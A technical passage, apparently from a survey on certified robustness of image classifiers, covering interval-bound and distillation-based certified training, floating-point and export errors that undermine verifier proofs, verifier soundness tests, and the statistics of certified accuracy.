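Training with interval bounds turned out to produce better certified networks than training with tighter relaxations, even though intervals are the loosest of the common bounds. Before 2018, researchers expected the opposite. One reason intervals work better is that training needs a loss that changes smoothly as the weights change. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, attributes the success of loose relaxations to their relative smoothness and continuity.

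CROWN's rule for the lower line of a ReLU, for example, can make the bound jump. Suppose a unit's input ranges from −1 to u. If u is 0.99, the rule sets the slope to 0 and the lower bound on the output is 0. If u is 1.01, it sets the slope to 1 and the bound drops to −1. A tiny change in the weights can therefore cause a large change in the loss that the gradient doesn't reflect. The interval bound is 0 in both cases.

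Melis and colleagues cite a finding that interval training, unlike training with other relaxations, makes a network's bounds tighter as they pass through the layers. For the 2018 MNIST network at ε = 0.3, plain intervals certified 91.79% of test images, nearly as many as the 91.95% that an exact solver certified.

### Certifying with a different bound

Training tightens the bound used in the loss but may not tighten others. For example, linear bounds are exact when every ReLU is stable, so training with them does not penalize terms that cancel. Interval bounds add the magnitudes of those terms, so they can fail to certify the resulting network.

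The choice of verifier matters most for recent training methods, which use interval bounds on only part of the ball or give them a small weight. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, retrained a CIFAR-10 network with one such method, SABR, using its published settings. At ε = 2/255, CROWN certified 46.3% of test images, whereas branch-and-bound had certified 62.8% for the original SABR network. CROWN certified 53.2% for a network trained with plain intervals, so a comparison using only CROWN would have wrongly ranked SABR below plain interval training. *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* (2024) describes a more extreme case, in which intervals certified almost nothing for networks trained with SABR and two similar methods, all tuned for resistance to attacks.

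### Smaller boxes and mixed losses

SABR, published in 2023, runs an attack first, then computes intervals over a small box around the attacked point instead of over the whole ball. The attack searches only points far enough from the ball's edge for the box to fit inside. In the original worked network at ε = 0.25, a box of radius 0.05 around (0.70, 0.5) gives a lower bound of −0.04 on the margin, which is much closer to the true minimum of 0.06 than the bound of −0.44 for the whole ball.

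The loss is no longer a valid upper bound, because the worst point may lie outside the box. *Cross-Input Certified Training for Universal Perturbations* (2024) notes that the loss is unsound but distorts training less. The certificates are still sound because a verifier checks the whole ball after training.

MTL-IBP runs the attack and the interval computation separately, and mixes the two losses:

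(1 − α) × loss at the attacked point + α × interval loss

Setting α = 0 gives adversarial training and α = 1 gives interval training. (This α is unrelated to the slopes in α-CROWN.) The related method CC-IBP mixes the margins instead of the losses. *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (2023), which introduced both methods, used α between 0.003 and 0.007 for CIFAR-10 at 2/255, but 0.3 at 8/255. At the smaller radius, a very small share of interval loss is enough to make the network verifiable, provided that the verifier uses branch-and-bound.

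The attack also matters much more at the smaller radius. Without it, MTL-IBP's certified accuracy fell from 63.2% to 36.1% at 2/255, but only from 35.2% to 33.6% at 8/255.

### Learning from a teacher network

The main new methods of 2026 use distillation, in which a student network learns to imitate a teacher network. The teacher is adversarially trained, so it is accurate but nearly impossible to certify. De Palma's CC-Dist trains the student with CC-IBP and adds a penalty when the student's activations before the final layer differ from the teacher's. AD-CERT, by Melis and colleagues, works like MTL-IBP, but at attacked points the student is trained to match the teacher's class probabilities for the unaltered image.

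Over six training runs on CIFAR-10 at an epsilon of 2/255, CC-Dist raised clean accuracy (accuracy on unperturbed images) from 79.8% with CC-IBP alone to 81.6%, and certified accuracy from 63.5% to 64.4%. At 8/255, it raised clean accuracy by one point, with no clear change in certified accuracy.

AD-CERT reports slightly higher certified accuracy than CC-Dist but lower clean accuracy. When Melis and colleagues ran CC-Dist in their own set-up at 2/255, its certified accuracy was 59.8%, compared with 64.6% in De Palma's set-up. They identify the teacher as the main remaining difference between the set-ups. The 4.8-point gap between set-ups is far larger than the half-point gap between the two methods' best published results.

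Better tuning of old methods gives gains of similar size. Kaulen and colleagues ran an automated search over the training settings of four methods. At an epsilon of 2/255, the search raised the clean accuracy of CROWN-IBP, an older method that combines intervals with CROWN, from 67.6% to 76.3% and its certified accuracy from 57.1% to 60.9%.

### Certified accuracy from 2018 to 2026

In 2018, Gowal and colleagues reported a verified error (100% minus the certified accuracy) of 8.05% on MNIST at ε = 0.3. The best earlier result was 19.32%. The table compares their results with the highest certified accuracies in the 2026 papers by Melis and colleagues and Kaulen and colleagues. All perturbations are measured in the ℓ∞ norm.

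| Dataset and ε | Clean, 2018 | Certified, 2018 | Clean, best recent | Certified, best recent | Recent method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 98.94% | 97.77% | 99.25% | 98.53% | AD-CERT |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 98.34% | 91.95% | 98.52% | 94.00% | Interval training, retuned |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 70.16% | 50.02% | 79.21% | 65.08% | AD-CERT |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 49.49% | 32.04% | 53.69% | 35.84% | AD-CERT |
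| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 49.49% | 32.04% | 54.84% | 40.39% | SortNet |

SortNet uses a special architecture with a Lipschitz constant of 1 rather than a ReLU network, so Melis and colleagues list it separately.

Progress has been large at 2/255 and small elsewhere. On MNIST at 0.3, the 2018 method with better settings has the best result, and AD-CERT, at 93.98%, is behind it by two images in 10,000. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that interval-based methods have probably reached a barrier there.

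A stronger verifier would barely raise the certified accuracy of AD-CERT's MNIST network at epsilon 0.3, because it could certify at most 66 more of the 10,000 test images. Of the 602 images without a certificate, the network misclassifies 115 without any perturbation, and AutoAttack finds counterexamples for another 421.

Small differences in the table mean little. Kaulen and colleagues found that certified and clean accuracy can have a standard deviation of up to half a point across training runs that differ only in random seed. The figures are probably also a little high, because researchers in this field commonly choose settings using test results. When Kaulen and colleagues instead chose settings using held-out training images, every method did worse on CIFAR-10 at 2/255.

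### Why networks for 0.3 are often trained at 0.4

The network with a verified error of 8.05% at ε = 0.3 was trained at ε = 0.4. Training enforces robustness only on the training images, and new images tend to have smaller margins, so if a network is trained at exactly 0.3, many test images may have thresholds just below 0.3. Training at 0.4 moves the drop in accuracy to a larger ε. The same network had a verified error of 4.48% at 0.2 and 14.88% at 0.4.

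No network can be robust on every training image at an epsilon of 0.4, because it cannot be robust on both of the closest training images of different digits above about 0.37. But the loss is an average, so training can still improve robustness on the other images while failing on a few such pairs.

Training at a larger ε also lowers clean accuracy somewhat. The 2018 network trained at 0.2 misclassified 1.06% of unperturbed test images, and the one trained at 0.4 misclassified 1.66%. For CIFAR-10, where there is less room to increase ε, Gowal and colleagues trained at only 10% above the target. Kaulen and colleagues found that the ratio of training ε to target ε was one of the most influential settings for interval training at 8/255, and that larger ratios gave higher certified accuracy.

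Training a network at ε = 0.4 therefore does not mean it is robust at 0.4, so a report should give both the training ε and the ε at which the network was certified.

### Where the loss of clean accuracy comes from

On MNIST, certified training lowers clean accuracy by less than one percentage point. The drop is much larger on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, where De Palma's adversarially trained teacher classified 78.2% of unperturbed images correctly and the certified student classified 55.1% correctly. Researchers disagree about whether the data, the bounds or the optimisation is mainly responsible.

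The argument from the data is that some classes overlap or lie so close together that a classifier that has to give one answer across a whole ball must get some images wrong. *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded Due to Bayes Errors*, a paper by Zhang and Sun cited in *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (2026), makes this argument. The Bayes error, the error rate of the best possible classifier, is above zero when the same input can belong to more than one class.

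Some limit of this kind must exist, but current ReLU networks do not seem to have reached it. SortNet certifies 40.4% of images at 8/255 with better clean accuracy than AD-CERT, so at least that much is possible on this data. The distances that Yang and colleagues measured also allow robustness at 0.11 on the CIFAR-10 training images, more than three times 8/255, though not necessarily on new images.

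The bounds clearly cause part of the drop in accuracy. Plain interval training discourages any feature that makes the intervals wide, even a useful one. At 2/255, replacing most of the interval loss with an attacked loss raised both clean and certified accuracy by about ten points, so much of the earlier drop was avoidable. At 8/255 the same change barely helped, and De Palma suggests that ReLU networks may have fundamental limits at that radius.

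Optimisation also matters. Better settings alone raised CROWN-IBP's clean accuracy at 2/255 by almost nine points. De Palma cites work showing that networks trained with tighter relaxations can represent more functions, which suggests that they perform poorly because they are hard to train. Overall, the evidence points to bounds and optimisation as the limits on performance at 2/255. At 8/255, it points more to the use of ReLU networks with interval bounds, since years of better training have gained so little there.

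### Controllers that stay verifiable under larger perturbations

Certified training also works for networks that output a control signal, such as a steering angle. *Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning*, by Wendl, Koller and colleagues, applies it to reinforcement learning, where a controller learns by trial and error to earn a reward. The method passes the whole set of perturbed inputs through the controller and penalises the size of the resulting output set. With a smaller output set, the control signal changes less under perturbation, so the controller can meet a given tolerance δ at a larger ε.

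Training on the penalty alone would favour a controller that always gives the same output, so training has to balance the penalty against the reward. The method does this by giving different gradients to different points in the output set.

The resulting controllers could be verified at perturbations up to nine times larger than was possible for controllers trained with standard reinforcement learning. That baseline had no robustness training, so the figure does not measure the advantage over adversarial training.

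## Checking that the certificate holds for the network that runs

A verifier proves a statement about a mathematical function, but the deployed network is a program running on particular hardware. A "verified" verdict can be false for that program for several reasons. The program rounds its numbers, and another machine may add them in a different order or at a different precision. The exported file or the preprocessing may differ from what the verifier analysed. The verifier may also have a bug.

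### How rounding can change a prediction

Networks usually run in 32-bit floating point, which keeps about seven significant digits and rounds after every operation. To make the effect easier to see, suppose a computer that keeps only three digits runs the worked network on the input (0.779, 0.497). This input is in the ball of radius 0.279 around (0.5, 0.5), where the network is robust with a minimum margin of 0.002.

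| Quantity | Exact | Three digits |
|---|---|---|
| x1 + x2 | 1.276 | 1.28 |
| z1 = x1 + x2 − 1 | 0.276 | 0.28 |
| z2 = x1 − x2 | 0.282 | 0.282 |
| Margin | 0.002 | −0.002 |

The proof at 0.279 is correct, but the computer misclassifies the input. If the program instead subtracts 1 from x1 before adding x2, every intermediate result fits in three digits and the computed margin is 0.002. The order of these two operations can therefore change the computer's prediction for the same network and input.

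Rounding is most likely to invalidate results close to ε*, where the minimum margin is close to zero. On the three-digit computer, x1 + x2 is the only step that needs rounding in this ball, and the error is at most 0.005. The minimum margin is 0.56 − 2ε, which is larger than 0.005 whenever ε is below 0.2775, so rounding can invalidate a proof only between 0.2775 and 0.28. At ε = 0.25, the minimum margin is 0.06, twelve times the largest possible error. Just above 0.28, rounding can give a true counterexample a positive margin when the computer runs the network on it.

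The affected range is usually far narrower with 32-bit arithmetic, though errors accumulate in deep networks. A search for ε* reaches this range because each step queries values closer to the threshold.

### Counterexamples to verified networks

Jia and Rinard found such failures in real networks in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020). They trained small convolutional networks for MNIST at ε = 0.1 and CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, both in ℓ∞, and verified them with the mixed-integer method of Tjeng and colleagues. For each dataset they took 32 test images with a robustness proof and darkened each one until it was only just provably robust. They then looked for inputs in the ball around the darkened image that the running network misclassified. The table shows how many of the 32 images yielded such an input, for five ways of computing the same network in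 32-bit arithmetic.

| Implementation | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix multiplication, CPU | 2 | 16 |
| Standard convolution, CPU | 3 | 12 |
| Matrix multiplication, GPU | 1 | 7 |
| Standard convolution, GPU | 3 | 6 |
| Winograd convolution, GPU | 7 | 25 |

Winograd convolution is a faster algorithm, but its rounding errors were about a hundred times larger than those of the other algorithms. The counts could be too low, because solver timeouts ended the search early for 14 MNIST images and 6 CIFAR-10 images. But they are weak evidence about ordinary images, which are rarely this close to the point where robustness fails.

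Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, chose the radius and left the images unaltered. For each MNIST test image, they found a nearby input that the network misclassified, then ran a verifier at a radius equal to that input's ℓ2 distance from the image. The verifier should have rejected every such radius. For a network with 100 hidden units, a mixed-integer verifier certified 1,531 of 9,671 radii (15.8%). For a network with a single hidden unit, β-CROWN certified 53 of 2,078 (2.6%).

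Part of this effect probably comes from rounding in the distance calculation, which could place a counterexample just outside the certified radius. When Jin and colleagues ran a stricter test on linear classifiers for MNIST, using a guaranteed upper limit on the distance, the highest success rate fell from 23.24% to 0.16%. They did not run this test on neural networks, so 15.8% may greatly overstate the rate of real violations.

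### Different machines give different answers

In floating-point arithmetic, unlike exact arithmetic, the order of a sum can change the result. In 32-bit arithmetic, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ evaluated from left to right is 0, because 2²⁴ + 1 needs one more binary digit than the format has. In 64-bit arithmetic it is 1. The reordered sum 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 is 1 in both. A GPU splits long sums among many processors, so the order can depend on the hardware, the software library and the number of images in a batch, and it sometimes changes from one run to the next.

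Szász and colleagues distinguish between theoretical and practical soundness. A verifier is theoretically sound if its bounds contain the network's exact output, even though the verifier itself computes in floating point, and practically sound if they contain every output the deployed network can produce. They proved that theoretical soundness does not guarantee practical soundness. More precise arithmetic in the verifier doesn't help, because it only brings the bounds closer to the exact output.

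They then tested eight verifiers in ten set-ups. They modified an MNIST network so that its predictions depended on the precision or order of certain additions. It classified 98.11% of test images correctly in some environments and 0.11% in others. In one case, using the same software on a GPU, changing only the batch size from one image to ten raised accuracy from 0.11% to 98.11%.

A practically sound verifier would certify none of these images. The table shows how many set-ups wrongly certified at least one of the first 100 test images.

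| What the predictions depended on | Set-ups with false certificates |
|---|---|
| Precision | 10 of 10 |
| Order of addition, easiest test | 0 of 10 |
| Order of addition, harder test | 6 of 10 |
| Order of addition, hardest test | 10 of 10 |

No verifier passed every test. However, none of the eight environments that Szász and colleagues tried used an order of operations that triggered the hardest network's bad behaviour. They argue that a verifier should allow for such an order anyway, since it is hard to list every order a complex system might use. Someone has to build such a network on purpose, so these results are most worrying when the network comes from an untrusted source. A malicious supplier could make it fail at any ε. For an ordinary network, the main risk is still near ε*.

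The problem has also occurred with ordinary competition queries. The organisers of VNN-COMP 2025 reran every reported counterexample on their own machine. Kaulen and colleagues write in the competition report that some counterexamples violated the property on one machine but not on another, which the organisers had not noticed in earlier years. The organisers therefore scored the results twice, first exactly and then with a tolerance of 10⁻⁶ for counterexamples.

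In the regular track, the tolerance raised the number of answers counted as wrong from 7 to 58. These counts exclude SobolBox, a sampling tool whose "verified" answers are not proofs. All 51 added cases were claimed proofs that conflicted with another tool's counterexample. Some of those proofs may be correct, since the tolerance also accepts as a counterexample a point that narrowly fails to violate the property.

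### Verifying the wrong network

Developers usually write and train a network in one program, then export it to a file for the verifier, often in the ONNX format. This step can introduce many errors unrelated to rounding. *TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways the exported network can differ from the original. Some exporters record only the operations performed during one sample run, so they can miss a branch that other inputs would take. The meaning of an operation can change between versions of the format. Other common errors involve the padding at the edges of an image, the order of the axes in an array, or a layer left in training mode.

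The verifier may then produce a valid proof about a network other than the one deployed. Preprocessing can cause a similar mismatch, for example when someone enters an ε in pixel units for a network that expects normalised inputs.

Changing the network after verification is just as risky. Suppose a deployment tool stores fewer digits to save memory, which changes the worked network's constant from 0.56 to 0.5. The minimum margin becomes 0.5 − 2ε, so the threshold drops from 0.28 to 0.25 and the earlier proof at ε = 0.275 no longer applies.

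Even a perfect export would not specify the order of operations. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) points out that ONNX files don't contain enough detail to verify the running code. The few studies that try to verify it usually write the network as a C program and verify that program.

### Bugs in the verifier

A false proof is hard to notice when nobody knows the right answer. At VNN-COMP 2023, the verifier Marabou reported proofs for every query in a benchmark of vision transformers, and no other tool found a counterexample. The organisers later found that Marabou's results were unsound.

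Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) addressed this in *SoundnessBench* by creating networks with known counterexamples. They trained each network to misclassify a few chosen points and to resist attacks everywhere else in the ball. They kept a counterexample only if neither AutoAttack nor a PGD attack with 1,000 random starts of 5,000 steps each found it. This left 206 hidden counterexamples in 26 small networks, at ε = 0.2 and 0.5. In the two networks they examined more closely, the hidden counterexamples were on average less than 0.001 from a correctly classified point, which helps explain why the attacks missed them.

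Any "verified" verdict on one of these 206 queries reveals a bug. Four verifiers took the test, with a limit of 100 seconds per query:

| Verifier | False proofs | Where |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 10 splitting neurons, 7 splitting inputs | Average pooling |
| NeuralSAT | 10 splitting neurons, 4 splitting inputs | Average pooling |
| Marabou, 2023 version | 29 | Tanh units and vision transformers |
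| Marabou, 2024 version | 0 | |
| PyRAT | 0 | |

α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT failed on the same networks because they share a library, auto_LiRPA, for computing bounds. An average-pooling layer replaces each small patch of an image with its average. The library assumed that neighbouring patches never overlap, and gave wrong bounds without a warning when they did. Its developers have since fixed this. Two tools that agree are therefore weaker evidence than they seem if they share code. The cause of Marabou's errors is unknown, though its developers suspect the interaction with an external solver.

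Producing no false proofs on SoundnessBench is only modest evidence that a verifier is sound, because a verifier that times out on every query would also produce none. PyRAT found none of the hidden counterexamples, and neither PyRAT nor the 2024 version of Marabou could run the transformer queries.

Bugs also affect simpler methods. In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) found that an earlier program that certifies networks with Lipschitz bounds underestimated those bounds when some layers had very small weights. For one such MNIST network, the program reported a certified accuracy of 98.42% at an ℓ2 radius of 1.58, but they found counterexamples for 8,682 of the images it had certified.

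### Rounding outwards

The usual protection against rounding error is to round every lower limit down and every upper limit up. On the three-digit computer, the sum 1.276 becomes the interval [1.27, 1.28], z1 becomes [0.27, 0.28], and the margin becomes [−0.002, 0.008]. The verifier then returns "undecided" instead of a false proof, and it will do so more often near ε*. When Jin and colleagues applied outward rounding to random linear classifiers, their attack no longer found any counterexample within the certified radius.

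Outward rounding covers the deployed network only if the verifier follows the same steps as the network. If the verifier subtracts 1 from x1 first, nothing needs rounding, and it reports a margin of exactly 0.002. A deployed program that adds x1 and x2 first still gets −0.002. The user has to trust that the deployed network uses the order, precision and rounding rules that the verifier assumed. When these are fixed and known, bound propagation can be practically sound, as Szász and colleagues prove for intervals. When the order varies, the verifier would need to find the order that gives the most extreme result. Sorting the numbers by size is not enough to find it, and Szász and colleagues suspect that the search is NP-hard.

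### Leaving an allowance on the margin

A simpler approach is to report "verified" only if the lower bound on the margin exceeds the largest possible rounding error. With an allowance of 0.005 for rounding, the example network is verified only below ε = 0.2775, but the proof holds on the three-digit computer for either order of addition.

In a real network, it is hard to find an allowance for rounding error that is large enough. For a sum of n products in 32-bit arithmetic, a textbook limit on the error is about n × 6 × 10⁻⁸ times the sum of the products' absolute values, whatever the order of addition. For 784 pixels with values up to 1 and weights of size 0.1, the limit is about 0.004 for a single unit in the first layer, and later layers can amplify the error. Actual errors are usually far smaller, so a rigorous allowance can cause many good proofs to be rejected. The limit also doesn't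 cover algorithms such as Winograd convolution, which compute different products. The guarantee still assumes that the error limit is correct and that the deployed software stays within it.

Subtracting a small constant from the certified radius is less reliable. Jin and colleagues show that the error in a computed radius depends on the data and the model, and can reach about 1,000 for a linear classifier with extreme values. They could also construct a classifier that had counterexamples within its certified radius after subtracting 0.1 from that radius.

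Another option, suggested by Jia and Rinard, is to restrict weights and activations to multiples of fixed step sizes. If the steps are large enough compared with the rounding error, the program can round each result to the nearest allowed value and remove the error completely. This requires changing the network, and coarse steps may lower its accuracy.

### Replaying counterexamples

To check a "falsified" verdict, it is enough to run the counterexample once in the deployed software, with the real preprocessing, and confirm that it lies within ε of the original input. This takes almost no time and removes the need to trust the verifier, although the distance must be measured accurately. A counterexample with a margin very close to zero may fail on another machine, so it is worth replaying on every type of hardware in use. If the results differ, the query is too close to ε* for either verdict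 to hold on all of the hardware.

### Checking the proof with a smaller program

Replaying cannot confirm a "verified" verdict, but some verifiers output a proof that a separate, much simpler program can check. For the worked network at ε = 0.25, the proof could be a list of the three finished cases with a bound for each. The checker must confirm that the cases cover the ball and that each bound is valid, but it doesn't need to decide where to split or search for good slopes. If an error in the verifier's search led to an invalid proof, the checker would reject it.

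The user still has to trust the checker and its arithmetic, and confirm that the network and property are the intended ones. A proof also needs an entry for every finished case, so a long search can produce a very large proof. Zhou and colleagues note that each existing proof-producing verifier is tied to a particular base verifier. Kaulen and colleagues describe mandatory proofs for "verified" verdicts as a long-term goal for the competition.

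### A certifier with a machine-checked proof

In May 2025, Tobler and colleagues proved the code of a robustness certifier correct. They wrote it in Dafny, a programming language with a tool that checks whether code meets a mathematical specification. The certifier uses a Lipschitz bound, the product of the layers' spectral norms. It calculates with exact fractions, so its own arithmetic introduces no hidden rounding error.

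The usual way to compute a spectral norm approaches the true value from below, which could make a certified radius too large. Tobler and colleagues used Gram iteration, which approaches it from above. Each step replaces the matrix M by MᵀM, which squares its spectral norm. After n steps, the certifier takes the square root of the sum of the squared entries, which is never less than the spectral norm of the resulting matrix. It then takes n more square roots to undo the squaring. For the first layer of the worked network, whose true norm is √2 ≈ 1.414, the bound starts at 2 and falls to 1.68 after one step and 1.54 after two. After 11 steps it is within 0.02% of the true value.

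On an MNIST network with eight hidden layers of 128 units, certified accuracy was 95.40% at an ℓ2 radius of ε = 0.3. That radius guarantees robustness in ℓ∞ only up to about 0.011, so the result isn't comparable with the ℓ∞ results at ε = 0.3 in earlier sections.

Computing the bounds took 17 minutes, after which certifying each image took about 8 milliseconds. A CIFAR-10 network took 19 hours. Certified accuracy was only 0.01 points lower than with the earlier, unverified program. The certifier currently handles only fully connected ReLU networks without bias terms, so it would not accept the network in the worked example.

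The Dafny certifier's guarantee depends on Dafny itself and on several mathematical facts that the code assumes without proof, such as the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The certifier also models the network in real arithmetic, so it does not rule out failures caused by rounding in the deployed network, such as Murray's counterexamples.

### Checking bounds in Lean

TorchLean uses Lean, a proof assistant in which a small core program checks every step of a proof. TorchLean represents the network as a graph of operations with exact mathematical definitions, and uses the same graph to run the network and to check bounds. Other tools can search for the bounds, but George and colleagues count a result as verified only after Lean has checked it.

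A verifier checked this way can currently prove much less. On 30 MNIST queries, Lean's checked version of CROWN proved 6, while an unchecked α-CROWN program proved 13 in less time. George and colleagues also certified a linear classifier on 318 of 360 test images of digits at an ℓ∞ epsilon of 0.02, and each check took well under a millisecond. However, the exact worst case is easy to compute for a linear classifier.

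TorchLean includes a bit-by-bit model of 32-bit arithmetic, which could help check that a proof holds for the running network. But the model is very slow. One stage of an experiment with a neural controller took about 1,212 seconds with it, compared with 0.015 seconds in ordinary Python.

The 30 MNIST queries used Lean's fast built-in floating-point numbers instead. Lean's core cannot check calculations that use them, so the six proofs also rely on the computer's arithmetic. They also rely on a Python program that converts the ONNX files. The proofs do not cover GPU code or hardware.

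### Checklist

Before relying on a "verified" verdict:

- Confirm that the verified weights are exactly the deployed ones. Verify again after any retraining, compression or change of precision.
- Include normalisation and other preprocessing in the verified network, and state ε with its norm and input scale.
- Run the exported and deployed networks on the same inputs, including some at the edge of the ball, and compare the scores.
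- Record the precision, hardware, software versions and batch size. Fix the order of operations if the software allows it.
- Find out whether the verifier rounds outwards, and whether it assumes the same order and precision as the deployed network.
- Require the lower bound on the margin to exceed a stated rounding allowance. Treat queries that fall short as undecided.
- Replay every counterexample in the deployed software, on each type of hardware.
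- Test the verifier on networks with known counterexamples that use the same kinds of layers as the deployed one.
- For important results, check the proof with a separate program, or repeat the query with a verifier that doesn't share the same bounding code.

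## What a robustness certificate establishes in use

Suppose a network's certified accuracy on MNIST is 90% at ε = 0.3 in ℓ∞, measured on 100 test images. For 90 of those images, the prediction is correct and no change of up to 0.3 per pixel alters it. This holds only for the weights that were verified, and only if the verifier is sound and the deployed program matches the verified network. The proofs also cover every smaller ε, but they establish nothing at 0.31 or for images outside the 100. They cover other norms only as far as the conversions in the first section allow.

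The 90% is the share of images that are certified, not the probability that an attack fails. Every attack within the ball fails on the 90 certified images, but an attack may succeed every time on the other ten, and an attacker who can choose which image to alter will choose one of those.

The other ten can include misclassified images, images with a counterexample, and images the verifier left undecided. The proportions vary a lot. Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024), in *CTBENCH*, compared certified training methods under the same conditions, and their results give this breakdown for three networks:

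| Dataset, ε and training | Certified | Misclassified without perturbation | Counterexample found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3, intervals | 93.8% | 1.5% | 4.2% | 0.5% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255, MTL-IBP | 64.4% | 21.2% | 11.1% | 3.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255, MTL-IBP | 35.4% | 45.7% | 18.3% | 0.6% |

On CIFAR-10, most images without a certificate are ones the network gets wrong anyway. A perfect verifier would raise certified accuracy by at most 3.3 percentage points at an epsilon of 2/255 and 0.6 points at 8/255.

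Certified accuracy also depends on the correct labels, which are unknown for new inputs. A verifier can still prove that the prediction is constant around an input as received. But *Position* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025) points out that such a proof does not show that the prediction is correct, because adversarial examples can have certificates too. In the worked network, an attacker with a perturbation limit of 0.7 could move the input from (0.5, 0.5) to (1.2, 0.5). The network predicts the other class there and at every point less than 0.42 away, so the altered input is more robust than the original, whose threshold is 0.28.

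A certificate rules out a successful attack up to its own radius, but not a larger attack or an ordinary mistake. Suppose an attacker moved x to x′, a distance of at most 0.3, and the verifier certifies x′ at 0.3. Then x lies inside the certified ball, so the attack did not change the network's prediction. Cullen and colleagues therefore go slightly too far when they conclude that a certificate gives no information about whether someone has attacked the input.

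### From 100 tested images to new ones

A proof about one image implies nothing certain about the next. Statistics can still estimate how many new images the verifier would certify, if the tested images are a random sample from the same source. The number certified then follows a binomial distribution, as in a poll. If a share p of n images has a certificate, the Wilson interval for the share in the whole source is

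( p + z²/2n ± z·√( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n )

with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. For 90 of 100 images this is (0.919 ± 0.062)/1.038, or 82.6% to 94.5%. For 9,000 of 10,000 it is 89.4% to 90.6%. Even if all 100 images have certificates, the data support only the claim, at 95% confidence, that the share is above 97%.

This interval estimates the share of images that one verifier can certify within one time limit. Its lower end, 82.6%, is also a safe lower limit for true robust accuracy, but true robust accuracy could exceed its upper end because undecided images may be robust. If three of the ten uncertified images were undecided, up to 93 of the 100 could be robust, and the interval for 93 of 100 ends at 96.6%. The true robust accuracy for the source is then between 82.6% and 96.6%, with at least 95% confidence.

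The calculation fails if the images are not a random sample. Many experiments use the first 100 test images, and the first 5,000 MNIST test images are cleaner and easier than the last 5,000. It also fails if someone used the same images to choose the training settings, which Kaulen and colleagues describe as common practice in certified training. Intervals of this kind do not account for a change of source, such as a new scanner or digits written in another country.

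### Ten networks that differ only in their random seed

Training the same design again can give a very different certified accuracy. In *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, Le and Cao (2026) trained ten small MNIST networks with the ordinary loss, changing only the random seed, and stopped each one when its test accuracy reached 99.4%. They then ran α,β-CROWN on the first 100 test images, allowing five minutes per query.

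| ε | Average certified accuracy | Standard deviation across networks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.006 | 81.6% | 22.3 points |
| 0.007 | 54.3% | 28.9 points |
| 0.008 | 22.3% | 20.5 points |

The standard deviation of ordinary accuracy was only 0.057 points, so accuracy gives almost no warning of these differences.

The spread is so large partly because these values of ε lie on the steepest part of the curve. Average certified accuracy falls there by about 30 points for every 0.001 increase in ε, so two networks whose thresholds differ by 0.001 can differ by 30 points at 0.007. The seed changed robustness by roughly a seventh when measured in ε. Some of the variation may also come from the verifier, since the figures count only the inputs it proved robust, and some networks are easier to verify than others.

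Le and Cao use this result to question published progress. They took the largest improvement in certified accuracy from each of 11 papers, none of which reported confidence intervals. These improvements ranged from 2.04 to 9.85 points, all smaller than 28.9. They conclude that results in this field are "likely unconvincing".

But most of those papers are about networks trained to be certifiable, while Le and Cao's networks had ordinary training. The seed matters much less for certifiable networks. *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (2021) repeated interval training with ten seeds, and Mao and colleagues repeated six certified training methods with three seeds each.

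| Source | Networks | Standard deviation of certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Le and Cao | Ordinary training, MNIST at 0.007 | 28.9 points |
| *On the Paradox of Certified Training* | Intervals, fully connected, MNIST at 0.3 | 2.45 points |
| *On the Paradox of Certified Training* | Intervals, convolutional, MNIST at 0.3 | 0.56 points |
| Mao and colleagues | Six methods, MNIST at 0.3 | 0.05 to 0.21 points |
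| Mao and colleagues | Six methods, CIFAR-10 at 2/255 | 0.09 to 0.68 points |

Randomised smoothing is similarly stable. In *Confidence-aware Training of Smoothed Classifiers for Certified Robustness* (2022), the standard deviation of the average certified radius over five seeds was less than 0.5% of the radius on MNIST and at most 4% on CIFAR-10.

With a standard deviation of 0.5 points and one run per method, the difference between two methods has a standard deviation of about 0.7 points. A gain of half a point could be luck, but a gain of five points almost certainly is not. Le and Cao's criticism therefore holds for the smallest gains. It also partly applies to the fully connected networks in the table, where the published figure of 74.0% was the best of the ten seeds and the average was 70.7%.

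Ten networks give only a rough estimate of the spread. Le and Cao's significance test assumes a normal distribution, which would give a 95% interval for the standard deviation of about 20 to 53 percentage points. A percentage cannot have a standard deviation above 50 points, so the normal distribution fits poorly here, though the spread is clearly large.

They also advise against training several networks and keeping the most robust, because its lead may not carry over to new images. This concern is reasonable for ordinary accuracy. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023), which they cite, the correlation between a seed's results on two sets of test images was only 3.1%. But for certified accuracy on MNIST, the correlation between the first 50 images and the next 50 was at least 96.6%, so some of the networks were more robust than others. On a dataset of photographs of possible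 frost on Mars, the correlation was as low as 31.1%. The networks differed by only about 6 points on that dataset, which is less than the sampling error of about 7 points for a share measured on 50 images. This could explain the weak correlation. Keeping the best network is reasonable if its certified accuracy is then measured on new images.

### Images that should change class

Local robustness assumes that every image in the ball deserves the same label, which is sometimes false at large ε. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, tried to turn MNIST digits into other digits without leaving the ball. For each of 100 test images, a program used small rotations and shifts to find a similar training image of another class, then used that image to alter the test image by at most ε. A researcher also altered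 50 images by hand. Forty people then labelled the images, and a change counted as successful if at least 70% of them chose the same new digit.

| ε | Successful changes by program | Successful changes by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

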